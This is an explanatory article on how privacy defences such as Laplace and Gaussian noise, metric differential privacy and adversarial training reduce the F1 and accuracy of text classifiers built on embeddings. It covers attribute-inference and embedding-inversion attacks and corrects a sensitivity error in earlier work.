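# What privacy defences cost text classifiers: F1 under differential privacy and embedding noise, across languages and datasets

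## What does a privacy defence change in a text classifier, and what does F1 measure?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam, or one to five stars. Most classifiers today work from an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that represents the text. An encoder, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, produces the embedding. The classifier's job, such as predicting a review's star rating, is the base task.

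An embedding usually contains more information than the classifier needs. Someone who obtains it can often guess the author's gender or age better than chance, and can sometimes reconstruct the text word for word. Privacy defences try to remove this extra information. Some add random noise to the embedding, some replace words before encoding, and others train the network so that private facts are hard to recover. All of them risk removing information the classifier uses. Researchers often report the resulting loss in performance as a fall in F1, a score from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100) that both false alarms and misses reduce.

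### From a review to a rating

Suppose a customer writes "The parcel came late and my daughter's present was broken" and gives the shop one star. In *You Are What You Write*, Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022) built a classifier that predicts the stars from the words, using reviews from the consumer site Trustpilot. A ready-made encoder such as BERT turns the review into an embedding. Two layers of 64 units each condense the embedding, and a further layer of 200 units leads to five probabilities, one per rating. The classifier predicts the rating with the highest probability.

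A defence can act at several points along this path. Plant and colleagues added random noise to the embedding just after it left the encoder. For word replacement, they swapped words throughout the dataset before any training began. Their trained defences changed the network's weights by penalising the network whenever a simulated attacker did well. For the noise and the word swaps, they trained and tested the rating classifier on the altered data, so the F1 they report is the score of a classifier that could adapt to the defence.

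The privacy risk arises mainly when embeddings leave a secure machine. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen, 2018) describes two examples. In the first, a phone computes an embedding and sends it to a model in the cloud, and an eavesdropper reads it on the way. In the second, a spam filter's operator receives only embeddings of emails and should not be able to profile the people who wrote them.

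Storage has since become a larger worry than transmission. Companies keep embeddings in vector databases so that search engines and language models can look up passages by meaning. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, describe three ways embeddings can leak: a user extracts them in bulk through an API, an attacker taps the channel between an AI agent and the database, or an insider leaves the database misconfigured. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, point out that if a firm deletes the text and keeps only the embeddings to reduce the personal data it holds, the text may still be recoverable.

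### Three attacks and their scores

Attribute inference predicts a private fact about a text's author from the text's embedding. In Coavoux and colleagues' version, the attacker takes texts whose authors' gender and age are known, passes them through the trained encoder, and trains a second network to predict those facts from the embeddings. Any texts labelled with these facts will do, so the attacker does not need the classifier's training data.

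The score is the attacker's accuracy or F1, and it means little without a baseline. On a set of blog posts, the attacker of Coavoux and colleagues predicted the author's gender correctly 63.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for always giving the same answer. On German Trustpilot reviews it was correct 75.2% of the time, but 75.2% of those reviews came from one gender, so it did no better than always guessing that gender. These results come from small recurrent networks, an older design, and are mainly of historical interest. Plant and colleagues later scored well above the baseline with BERT-era encoders.

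Embedding inversion tries to recover the text itself from its embedding. The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. One network guesses the text, then a second repeatedly compares the embedding of the guess with the stolen embedding and revises the guess. Elaasar and Lopes trained this attack against two commercial encoders and one older open one, and tested it on English texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capital letters and stray spaces, the attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts.

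Exact match counts a reconstruction with even one wrong word as a total failure, while Rouge-L gives partial credit. Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and converts its length into a score from 0 to 100. If the original is "my parcel arrived late" and the reconstruction is "the parcel came late", two of the four words match in order and the score is 50. Elaasar and Lopes measured a Rouge-L of 86.1 on the health-related prompts.

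That figure probably overstates the attack's success somewhat. Many of the prompts follow stock patterns ("What are the symptoms of..."), and Elaasar and Lopes did not test how much a network could guess from those patterns without the embedding. Chen and colleagues did run such a check on their own attack, which uses leaked pairs of texts and embeddings to learn a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. With 1,000 pairs, the attack reached a Rouge-L of 45.75 against the encoder T5, compared with 7.09 when random numbers replaced the embeddings. With a single pair, it reached about 10.

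*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares what the published inversion methods require. All of them need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and their embeddings, though they may not need much. Attackers can easily get access to the encoder when it is a commercial service.

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Its natural measures are the false-positive rate (how often the attacker wrongly concludes that someone was in the data) and the false-negative rate (how often the attacker misses someone who was). The attack targets the trained model and the people whose data trained it. DP-SGD, a training method that clips and adds noise to each model update, protects those people, but not a customer whose review arrives after training and whose embedding is sent across a network.

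### What ε allows

Many defences come with a mathematical promise called differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, give the standard form. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

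Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Changing the input to a neighbouring one can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. A small budget means each output must be about equally likely for both inputs, which takes a lot of noise.

Because ε is an exponent, values that look similar can give very different privacy guarantees. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 163,000 at ε = 12. Suppose one input produces a particular output once in a million runs. At ε = 1, a neighbouring input may produce that output at most 2.7 times in a million runs. At ε = 12, the limit is about 163,000 times in a million, or 16% of runs, and an observer who sees the output can be nearly certain which of the two inputs produced it.

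The same inequality limits how low an attacker's error rates can be. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal show that the false-positive rate plus e^ε times the false-negative rate is at least 1, and that the same holds with the two rates swapped. Adding the two conditions shows that, when two neighbouring inputs are equally likely, the attacker's accuracy in telling them apart is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

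| ε | e^ε | Highest possible accuracy in telling two equally likely inputs apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 12 | 162,755 | 99.9994% |

These are upper bounds, so a mechanism may leak far less than its ε allows. At ε = 8 or 12, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, which is one reason researchers also run attacks.

The privacy guarantee depends on which inputs count as neighbours and who adds the noise. In central differential privacy, a trusted curator holds everyone's raw data and adds noise to the output, such as a statistic or a trained model. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, note that this definition is hard to apply to text, since it is unclear whether the "individual"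 in a collection of documents should be a person, a document or a single word.

Local differential privacy needs no curator, because each person randomises their own data before anyone else sees it. Any two possible inputs count as neighbours, so the noisy embedding of the complaint about the late parcel must be hard to tell from that of any other review, even a very positive one. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) states that when each user sends a single record and ε is small, the collected data become practically useless.

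The accuracy ceiling in the table applies to the classifier as well as the attacker. If good and bad reviews are equally common and each embedding satisfies local differential privacy at ε = 0.1, no classifier can separate them with more than 52.5% accuracy. A strict local guarantee cannot hide the author's gender while leaving the rating visible, because it applies equally to every difference between reviews.

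Metric differential privacy loosens the guarantee as the distance between two inputs grows. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it by replacing e^ε with e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d is a chosen distance between the inputs. Similar texts must stay hard to tell apart, but very different texts may remain distinguishable. With ε = 12, the factor is about 3.3 for two inputs at distance 0.1 and about 163,000 at distance 1. This suits a classifier, which needs to tell a rave review from a complaint, but it gives weaker protection to any private fact that puts texts far apart.

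The choice of distance varies. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) lists straight-line distance between word embeddings, a distance between sentence embeddings that accounts for correlations between dimensions, and a measure of how far one text's words must move to match another's. It also warns that ε is meaningless without the distance and its scale. If the same distances are measured in units ten times smaller, ε = 12 becomes ε = 1.2, though the mechanism is unchanged. Plant and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for local noise and ε = 20 for metric word replacement, but we can't conclude from those values that the local noise was 200 times more private.

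In each form, the amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the largest change in output that a change of input can cause. The Laplace mechanism, for instance, draws noise whose scale is sensitivity divided by ε. The protection is limited in each form, and Klymenko and colleagues stress that an attacker can still make inferences. The writer of the text gets plausible deniability, because the attacker cannot be sure that a recovered keyword was really in the text.

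### F1 and the score for knowing nothing

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews, 200 have one star. A classifier labels 250 reviews as one-star, and 150 of those labels are right. Its precision (P) is the share of its one-star labels that are correct, 150/250 or 0.60. Its recall (R) is the share of the real one-star reviews that it found, 150/200 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), or 0.667. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

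Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to use:

F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual).

In the example, this is 300/450. If the classifier never predicts a class, precision is zero divided by zero, but this version of the formula still gives an F1 of 0.

A classifier with several classes has an F1 score for each class, and these must be averaged to give a single score. Macro F1 counts every class equally. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, so a rare class hardly affects it. The choice of average can change which classifier ranks higher. Opitz examined a 2017 tweet-sentiment contest whose organisers ranked entries by average recall, and found that one of the two joint winners had a weighted F1 of 64.5, while the fifth-placed entry had 66.4.

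Two different formulas are called macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, while the other averages precision and recall across classes and then combines the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Papers often don't make clear which formula they used. Of 42 overview papers for classification contests that Opitz checked, fewer than a quarter printed a formula.

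Now take a predictor that ignores its input. There are two classes, the commoner one has share p, and the predictor always names it. For that class the correct share is p, the predicted share is 1 and the actual share is p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The other class gets 0. Hence

macro F1 = p/(1 + p), and weighted F1 = 2p²/(1 + p).

Both versions of macro F1 give the same value here if the precision of the class the predictor never outputs is set to 0. The weighted formula also holds for any number of classes, because each class the predictor never outputs adds 0 to the sum.

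| Share of the commoner class | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.537 | 0.537 | 0.349 | 0.375 |
| 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.412 | 0.576 |
| 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.474 | 0.853 |

The floor is the score that a predictor reaches with no information about the input. For weighted F1, the floor is very high when most examples in the dataset belong to one class, so a classifier that scores 0.85 may be excellent or may be giving every input the same label.

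The row for 0.537 comes from Plant and colleagues, who compared the ready-made encoders with a simpler one trained only on the reviews. The gender attacker had an accuracy of 0.537 and an F1 of 0.375 on the simpler encoder's embeddings. These figures fit a predictor that always names the more common gender, scored by weighted F1; macro F1 would have been 0.349. The age attacker's figures, 0.599 and 0.449, also fit the weighted formula. The paper reports that same pair for the star-rating task, so either the rating classifier also gave a single answer every time or the repetition is a mistake. The gender attacker's F1 is also 0.375 under several of the defences, which is consistent with it always naming the more common gender there too.

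A predictor with no information about gender can score above the floor of 0.375, and scores below it are also possible. If the predictor guesses at random, naming each gender as often as it occurs, its precision and recall for each class equal that class's share. With p = 0.537, this gives a weighted F1 of about 0.50. So when a defence lowers an attacker's F1 from 0.765 to 0.375, part of the fall may reflect the attacker's switch from varied answers to one constant answer. Accuracy would show less of this effect, because it is 0.537 for the constant answer and about 0.50 for the random guesses.

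This is also why floors measured with random embeddings tend to be higher than those calculated with the formula. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on random numbers for a balanced two-class task and got an F1 of 56.02 out of 100, where giving the same answer every time would have scored about 33. Their test set had only 200 sentences, so chance alone can easily move such a score by three or four points.

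### Reading a privacy-utility curve

Almost every privacy defence has an adjustable strength, and increasing it improves privacy but usually lowers F1. A single F1 score measured under a defence is therefore not very informative. A privacy-utility curve plots the score on the base task against a measure of privacy, with one point for each strength setting.

Chen and colleagues' results on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, can be sketched as a graph with F1 on the vertical axis and the Rouge-L of their inversion attack on the horizontal axis, reversed so that privacy increases to the right. The T5 encoder without noise is at the upper left, with an F1 of 89.5 and a Rouge-L of 25.06. Random embeddings set the floor at the lower right, with an F1 of 56.02 and a Rouge-L of 6.57. A defence traces a path between these two points. Moderate random noise, for example,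 gives an F1 of 79 and a Rouge-L of 9.57. A defence that did not reduce F1 would trace a horizontal line across the top.

F1 and Rouge-L scores can mislead unless each is compared with its floor. The useful range of F1 starts near 56, so when noise lowers F1 from 89.5 to 79, the classifier loses about a third of that range. A Rouge-L of 9.57 is only three points above what the attack gets from random numbers.

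Some researchers put ε on the horizontal axis instead. A correctly derived ε holds against every attacker, including future ones, though a large ε guarantees very little. An attack score measures how well one particular attacker did, and Coavoux and colleagues warned that a single attacker's failure is not enough evidence that an embedding is safe. A stronger attack would move the undefended point and the points along the curve to the left, towards less privacy, without changing any F1 score.

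## How much F1 is lost when Laplace noise is added to an embedding?

The loss ranges from nothing to almost everything the classifier had learned, depending on how large the noise is compared with the distance between the classes. With noise meant to give ε = 1, one BERT-based sentiment classifier fell from 92% accuracy to 60%. At ε = 16, it had no measurable loss. The best-known report of strong privacy with almost no loss in performance miscalculates sensitivity, so its true ε values are hundreds of times larger than stated.

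The main studies report accuracy, not F1. Accuracy equals macro F1 when there are two equally common classes and the classifier mistakes each for the other equally often. The two measures can differ a lot when there are many classes of unequal size.

### The mechanism, step by step

Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, set out the recipe that later researchers copied or corrected. Their system, DPNR, works as follows:

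1. BERT turns the text into an embedding of 768 coordinates.
2. The user's device subtracts the smallest coordinate from all of them and divides by the range, so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1.
3. The device draws 768 independent random numbers from a Laplace distribution with scale Δf/ε, where Δf is the sensitivity, and adds one to each coordinate.
4. The server's classifier predicts the label from the noisy result.

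During training, Lyu and colleagues add the same amount of noise, so both the encoder and the classifier can adapt to it.

A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides, and its standard deviation is about 1.41 times its scale. If Δf is 1 and ε is 0.1, the scale is 10, so the typical noise on a coordinate is about 14, while the coordinate itself is at most 1.

A classifier can still work under this much noise by combining weak evidence from all 768 coordinates. Suppose one-star and five-star reviews are equally common. All five-star reviews share one embedding, and all one-star reviews share another that is lower by 0.1 on every coordinate. A simple classifier adds up the coordinates and checks which side of the midpoint the total falls on. The two totals differ by 76.8, so each lies 38.4 from the midpoint. The noise partly cancels in the sum, so its standard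 deviation is only √768, or about 27.7, times that of the noise on one coordinate, which gives 39.2 at ε = 1. The classifier makes a mistake when the noise exceeds 38.4 in the wrong direction, about 16% of the time.

| ε used to set the noise (Δf = 1) | Standard deviation of the noise in the total | Accuracy | Ceiling under local differential privacy at this ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,919 | 50.4% | 50.2% |
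| 0.1 | 392 | 53.9% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 78 | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 39 | 83.6% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 20 | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 4 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

The accuracy column follows Φ(0.98ε), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. No other linear classifier does better here. A non-linear rule that limits the influence of any single coordinate is more accurate, reaching about 55% at ε = 0.1 and 91% at ε = 1, because Laplace noise produces occasional extreme values that a plain sum counts in full.

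Accuracy rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off when plotted against ε on a logarithmic axis. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the noise tenfold but adds less than four points, because the noise is still ten times the distance to the midpoint. Between 0.5 and 2, the noise and that distance are about the same size, and accuracy rises by 29 points. Above 2, accuracy barely improves because hardly any mistakes remain.

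The position of the steep part depends on how much the classes differ. If they differed by 0.01 per coordinate, the steep part would move to values of ε ten times larger. An experiment that only tests values of ε within one flat part of the curve will therefore show no effect of ε. In real data, reviews with the same rating differ from one another, so the right-hand plateau is below 100%.

### Why the sensitivity is 768 and not 1

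In every row of the table, the classifier scores above the ceiling in the last column. No classifier can do that if the privacy guarantee holds, so the noise must be too small for the stated ε.

Lyu and colleagues mistakenly set the sensitivity, Δf, to 1 because a coordinate confined to [0,1] can change by at most 1. That is correct for one coordinate, but the Laplace mechanism needs the L1 distance, which is the sum of the changes over all coordinates. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. One vector is 0 in the first coordinate and 1 in all the others, and the second vector is the reverse. Both satisfy the rescaling, but they differ by 1 in every coordinate, so their L1 distance equals the number of coordinates.

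For BERT, the actual ε is 768 times the stated one. Noise set for ε = 0.1 guarantees only ε = 76.8, so the probability of an output can differ between two texts by a factor of about 10³³. Maheshwari and colleagues call such guarantees "essentially void".

Treating each coordinate as a separate release also shows the error. Each release may leak up to ε, and the leaks add up. Zheng (2025) uses this accounting in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, assigning a total budget of dε to d coordinates that each receive ε.

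Lyu and colleagues promised a weaker guarantee than full local differential privacy, covering only pairs of texts that differ in a single word. This does not fix the calculation, because changing one word can shift all 768 coordinates of a BERT embedding, and they gave no tighter limit on the shift than the [0,1] range.

According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the earlier method that Lyu and colleagues cited for their rescaling increased the noise with the number of values, but Lyu and colleagues omitted that step. Plant and colleagues then repeated the error in CAPE, a 2021 defence that combines noise with adversarial training. Maheshwari and colleagues also mention a separate error that Ivan Habernal found in ADePT, a system for rewriting text privately. Its designers used Laplace noise but measured sensitivity as straight-line distance.

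The simplest fix is to raise the noise scale to 768/ε. In the worked example, accuracy is then only 50.5% at ε = 10, and reaching 84% requires ε = 768.

### DPNR's flat scores

Lyu and colleagues tested DPNR on three English datasets, classifying American Trustpilot reviews by sentiment, and news articles and blog posts by topic. Without noise, accuracy was 85.5%, 78.8% and 97.1% respectively. At ε = 0.05, their strongest noise, it was 85.7%, 80.9% and 96.7%. At ε = 5, with a hundredth of the noise, it was 85.9%, 79.6% and 96.7%. They were surprised to find no clear relationship between noise and accuracy, and guessed that BERT's pretraining and internal normalisation make it resistant to noise.

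A partial explanation is that training an encoder with the noise can push the classes further apart. If the gap in the worked example grew from 0.1 to 1, the whole curve would shift to values of ε ten times smaller.

At ε = 0.05 the noise scale is 20. Even if the encoder placed two equally common classes at opposite corners of the [0,1] cube, the best possible classifier would tell them apart only about 75% of the time. Yet DPNR reportedly classified ten blog topics correctly 96.7% of the time. The noise in the experiment was probably weaker than described in the paper, so these scores are poor evidence that classifiers can tolerate noise of that size. The Trustpilot scores would be weak evidence anyway, since always predicting the most common sentiment already gives 79.4%.

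On the blog posts, an attacker's average accuracy at guessing the author's age group and gender fell from 66.1% to 50.3% at ε = 0.05, slightly below the 53.0% from always guessing the most common group. Whatever noise DPNR applied seems to have hidden age and gender from that attacker while still letting the classifier identify the topic.

DPNR can also delete random words before encoding. Lyu and colleagues proved that deleting a share μ of the words lowers the privacy budget from ε to ln[(1 − μ)e^ε + μ], so deleting half the words lowers a budget of 1 to 0.62. Unlike the noise, deletion visibly reduced accuracy, which fell to 82.9% on the blog posts when 80% of the words were deleted. The benefit also depends on the starting budget being correct. If its true value is 768, deleting half the words lowers it only to about 767.3.

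### FEDERATE: correct noise and a trained encoder

Maheshwari and colleagues built the correction into their system, FEDERATE, which divides each embedding by the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, so that the absolute values add up to 1. Two such vectors can differ by at most 2 in L1 distance, however many coordinates they have, so Laplace noise of scale 2/ε gives a valid privacy guarantee.

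Normalising does not by itself make the task easier, because it shrinks the signal too. For example, embeddings might have coordinates that average 0.5, with class differences of 0.1 that are positive on half the coordinates and negative on the rest. Dividing by the sum of the coordinates, 384, reduces each difference to 0.00026, and a linear classifier again needs ε = 768 to reach 84%.

FEDERATE's trainable layers before the noise help because they can learn to concentrate the useful difference between classes in a few coordinates. Noise that would destroy this difference if it were spread over 768 coordinates does little harm when it fills only one. In the extreme case, one class sits at +1 on a single coordinate and the other at −1, and accuracy is 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), or 70% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 8.

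FEDERATE also trains the encoder against a simulated attacker. Maheshwari and colleagues compared the full system with noise alone and with adversarial training alone on two text datasets. One contains tweets labelled happy or sad, with dialect (African American or Standard American English) as the private attribute. The other contains online biographies labelled with one of 28 occupations, with gender as the private attribute. "Leakage" is the accuracy of an attack that infers the private attribute.

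| | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.1% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 75.9% |
| Noise only | 71.5% | 66.3% | 77.9% | 62.2% |
| Simulated attacker only | 75.2% | 88.1% | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| FEDERATE | 75.2% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 56.9% |

The noise-only row shows DPNR's method with the sensitivity corrected, which loses 0.6 points on the tweets and 1.4 on the biographies. FEDERATE scores higher than the undefended classifier on the tweets because hiding dialect helped on this unusual dataset. Maheshwari and colleagues trained on a set in which most African American English tweets were happy and most of the others were sad, then tested on a balanced set, where a classifier that had learned to use dialect as a shortcut did worse.

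Maheshwari and colleagues found these small losses with large privacy budgets (ε from 8 to 20), so the measured leakage is better evidence of privacy than the formal guarantee. For each method, they also picked the fairest model among those within one point of the best validation accuracy, which favours settings with less noise.

In their results at fixed values of ε, accuracy on the biographies with noise only fell from 77.8% at ε = 16 to 75.0% at ε = 12, 70.9% at ε = 10 and 64.8% at ε = 8. On the tweets, it stayed between 71.3% and 71.8% over the same range. The two-class tweet task was still on its upper plateau, while the 28-class biography task was already on the steep part of its curve. This fits the worked example, since an encoder has to keep 28 groups apart within the same limited space. FEDERATE's accuracy on the biographies was almost the same as with noise alone at every setting,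 so the simulated attacker did not recover the lost accuracy there, but it did lower leakage by one to three points.

### DP-Forward: Gaussian noise inside the network

*DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, for which sensitivity is measured by the straight-line (L2) distance between two outputs. This suits embeddings with many coordinates. For example, opposite corners of the cube [0,1]^768 are 768 apart in L1 distance but only 27.7 apart in L2 distance.

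DP-Forward runs the text through BERT up to a chosen layer. The output is a matrix with one row per token (a word or part of a word), or a single vector at the end of the encoder. The system rescales this output to a fixed length C, so two outputs can be at most 2C apart, and then adds Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise cannot satisfy pure differential privacy, so the guarantee includes a small allowance δ, here 0.00001, by which the probabilities may exceed the usual limit.

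Du and colleagues found in pilot tests that "matrix Gaussian" noise worked best when it was equal everywhere, although the name suggests that rows and columns might receive different amounts. They also derived the exact condition under which such noise is private. Using this condition instead of the textbook Gaussian formula improves accuracy by up to about three points.

They tested three English tasks with noise added to BERT's final output: classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2), classifying the sentiment of whole film reviews (IMDb), and judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing (QQP).

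| Local ε | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.2% | 53.5% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 60.2% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 66.9% | 62.2% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 77.4% | 70.9% | 76.9% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| No noise | 91.8% | 83.8% | 90.2% |

These results look much more like the worked example than DPNR's do. On QQP, accuracy barely changes between ε = 0.5 and 1, where it is about what a classifier would get by always answering that the questions differ. It rises quickly as ε increases further. On SST-2, accuracy levels off, with 91.3% at ε = 12 and 91.9% at ε = 16.

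The number of coordinates hardly affected accuracy. When Du and colleagues compressed the final embedding from 768 coordinates to 16 before adding noise, SST-2 accuracy at ε = 8 rose from 87.4% to 88.3%. This is expected when the noise is Gaussian and the embedding has a fixed norm, because accuracy then depends on the straight-line distance between the classes, regardless of the number of coordinates.

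Even so, the scores are higher than the stated noise should allow. At ε = 8 and a sensitivity of 2C, the exact condition requires a standard deviation of about 1.2C. With that much noise, no classifier could exceed about 80% on two equally common classes, yet the table lists 87.4% for SST-2 and 81.1% for IMDb. The most likely explanation is that the experiments used a sensitivity of C, which halves the noise and raises the limit to about 95%. Du and colleagues also give a noise variance of about 0.6 for this setting with C = 1, well below the required 1.4. If the experiments did use a sensitivity of C, the privacy guarantee for the ε = 8 row is only about ε = 19. That error would be far smaller than DPNR's, but the table would still understate how much performance is lost at each ε.

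Du and colleagues also report much better accuracy at budgets that look stricter, such as 88.7% on SST-2 at ε ≈ 1. These are central privacy budgets, which hold only if someone shuffles all users' noisy training examples so that nobody can link an example to its author. Shuffling strengthens the guarantee for the training set, but a customer who later sends in a single review gets only the weaker local guarantee.

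In that central setting, adding the noise at or near the end of the network usually worked best. At ε ≈ 8, SST-2 accuracy was 62.8% with noise on the input layer and 90.6% with noise on the final output. One reason is that the early layers produce a whole matrix, so the same fixed length is split among all its tokens. DP-SGD, which protects only the training data, reached 87.6% at the same privacy budget.

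On SST-2, DP-Forward reduced the share of tokens that an inversion attack recovered from input embeddings from 100% to 18%, but the classifier also lost most of its accuracy with noise at that layer. The evidence on attribute inference is stronger, because it comes from the final embedding, where the sentiment classifier still worked well. An attacker who guessed a film's genre from that embedding was right 68.7% of the time without a defence and 27.6% with DP-Forward, no better than always guessing the most common genre.

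All three systems use encoders from BERT's generation or earlier, and no known study repeats these experiments with a current encoder. Later work has added a theory of the drop in performance.

### Can the loss be predicted without running the experiment?

Zheng's theory combines a classifier's robustness radius, θ, with the probability that the noise stays within that radius. The radius is the furthest that every coordinate of an input can move, in any direction, without changing the classifier's answer. Zheng estimates it by querying the classifier at random points around the input. For Laplace noise on one coordinate between 0 and 1, the probability is 1 − e^(−θε). If θ is 0.3, the classifier's answer stays the same at least 45% of the time at ε = 2, and guaranteeing 80% requires an ε of about 5.4.

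When noise is added to d coordinates, an already trained classifier is predicted to give the noisy input the same answer as the clean one at least a fraction (1 − e^(−θε))^d of the time. This bound does not cover retraining on noisy data, which all three systems above depend on.

Zheng checked the theory by drawing 2,000 noisy versions of an input and counting how often the model's answer stayed the same. On a stroke-risk dataset with noise added to age and body-mass index, the theory's predictions matched the measured rates closely for logistic regression and somewhat less well for a random forest, whose stable region has a less regular shape. To improve the fit, Zheng lets the region extend further in some directions than in others.

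The fit was much worse for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 49 pixels. Predicted accuracy stayed close to its minimum until ε passed 4 per pixel, or 196 in total, while measured accuracy was well above that. The theory still ranked the types of noise in the right order. Zheng left Laplace noise out of this test because it pushes so many pixels outside their valid range.

The bound is practically useless for a text embedding. In the worked example, with 768 coordinates and θ = 0.05, the guaranteed survival rate at ε = 10 per coordinate is about 10⁻³¹¹, yet the simple classifier is right nearly every time. Guaranteeing 84% would take an ε of about 168 per coordinate, but the classifier reaches 84% at ε = 1. The gap arises because the theory counts an input as safe only if every coordinate stays within its limits, whereas a classifier that adds up coordinates can still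 be right when most of them have large errors, as long as those errors cancel.

The ranking of noise types may be more useful. Zheng calculates that, at ε = 2 and θ = 0.3, a piecewise mechanism stays within the radius 86% of the time, about twice as often as Laplace noise. This mechanism draws a replacement value from [0,1] and favours values near the original. It was generally the best option in Zheng's tests, but those used tables and images, not text.

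## Does replacing words under metric differential privacy cost less?

Replacing words under metric differential privacy lowers accuracy only slightly if most words come back unchanged, but the loss is large when most are replaced. In a 2024 benchmark, the best-known mechanism lowered a film-review classifier's accuracy from 84.5% to 75.0% when it replaced 79% of the words, and to 56.8%, not far above guessing, when it replaced 97%. Some mechanisms lose less accuracy by choosing only close neighbours as replacements, but then an observer can narrow the original word down to a short list. Because ε values under metric and local differential privacy aren't comparable, a smaller loss at the same ε is not evidence of a better trade-off.

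### Noise on a single word

Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, proposed the mechanism that most later work builds on. It needs a ready-made table of word vectors such as GloVe, in which words with similar meanings lie close together. For each word in a text, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Look up the word's vector, a list of n numbers.
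2. Draw a random direction, with every direction equally likely.
3. Draw a length from a Gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε.
4. Add noise of that direction and length to the vector, and output the vocabulary word nearest to the result.

The output is ordinary text, so the rest of the system needs no changes.

The average noise length is n/ε, where n is the number of dimensions. With 300 dimensions and ε = 10, the average is 30, and the length rarely differs from it by more than a few units. *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Carpentier and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same kind of vectors, a word's nearest neighbour is about 5.8 away on average. Many words still come back unchanged, even though the noise is about five times as long as that distance.

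This is because in n = 300 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the line between any two given words, and only the noise along that line affects which of the two is nearer. That noise has a standard deviation of √(n+1)/ε, or 1.7 at ε = 10. The neighbour ends up nearer than the original word only if the noise towards it exceeds 2.9, half the distance between the two words, which happens about 5% of the time.

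The table applies this calculation to a word with average distances. The last column comes from *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2024), which benchmarked the mechanism on film reviews.

| ε | Average noise length | Chance that the noisy vector is nearer to the original than to its nearest neighbour | Words replaced in film reviews |
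|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 57% | 98% |
| 5 | 60 | 80% | 97% |
| 10 | 30 | 95% | 79% |

At ε = 10 the mechanism still replaces most words, because the vocabulary has 400,000 entries, but it seldom chooses the nearest neighbour. Each distant word is less likely to be chosen than the nearest neighbour, yet there are so many that together they are chosen far more often. Asghar and colleagues found that the output is nearly always either the original word or an unrelated one. They suggest an extra step that ranks the neighbours of the chosen word and picks among them, favouring the closest. This restores near-synonyms to the output without weakening the guarantee, though they didn't test it on a classifier.

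In one review from the film dataset, none of the 20 words survived replacement at ε = 5, and five survived at ε = 10. The five included "bored", which gives a sentiment classifier most of the information it needs. With common words removed, the phrase "movie walk fall asleep" became "hiroshima vampyre sandal kilcher" at ε = 5 and "movie stooped reacting sleep" at ε = 10. Later in the review, "minute end really really bored" became "mib cowgirl puzzle coldest stv" at ε = 5 and "minute dillon unable lot bored" at ε = 10.

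The guarantee weakens as more words differ. For two texts of the same length, Feyisetan and colleagues define the distance as the sum of the distances between the words in each position, and they prove that the probability of any output differs by a factor of at most e^(ε × that sum). If two 20-word reviews differ in one word, and the two words are nearest neighbours 5.8 apart, the exponent at ε = 10 is 58 and the factor can be up to about 10²⁵. If all 20 words differ by that distance, the exponent is 1,160.

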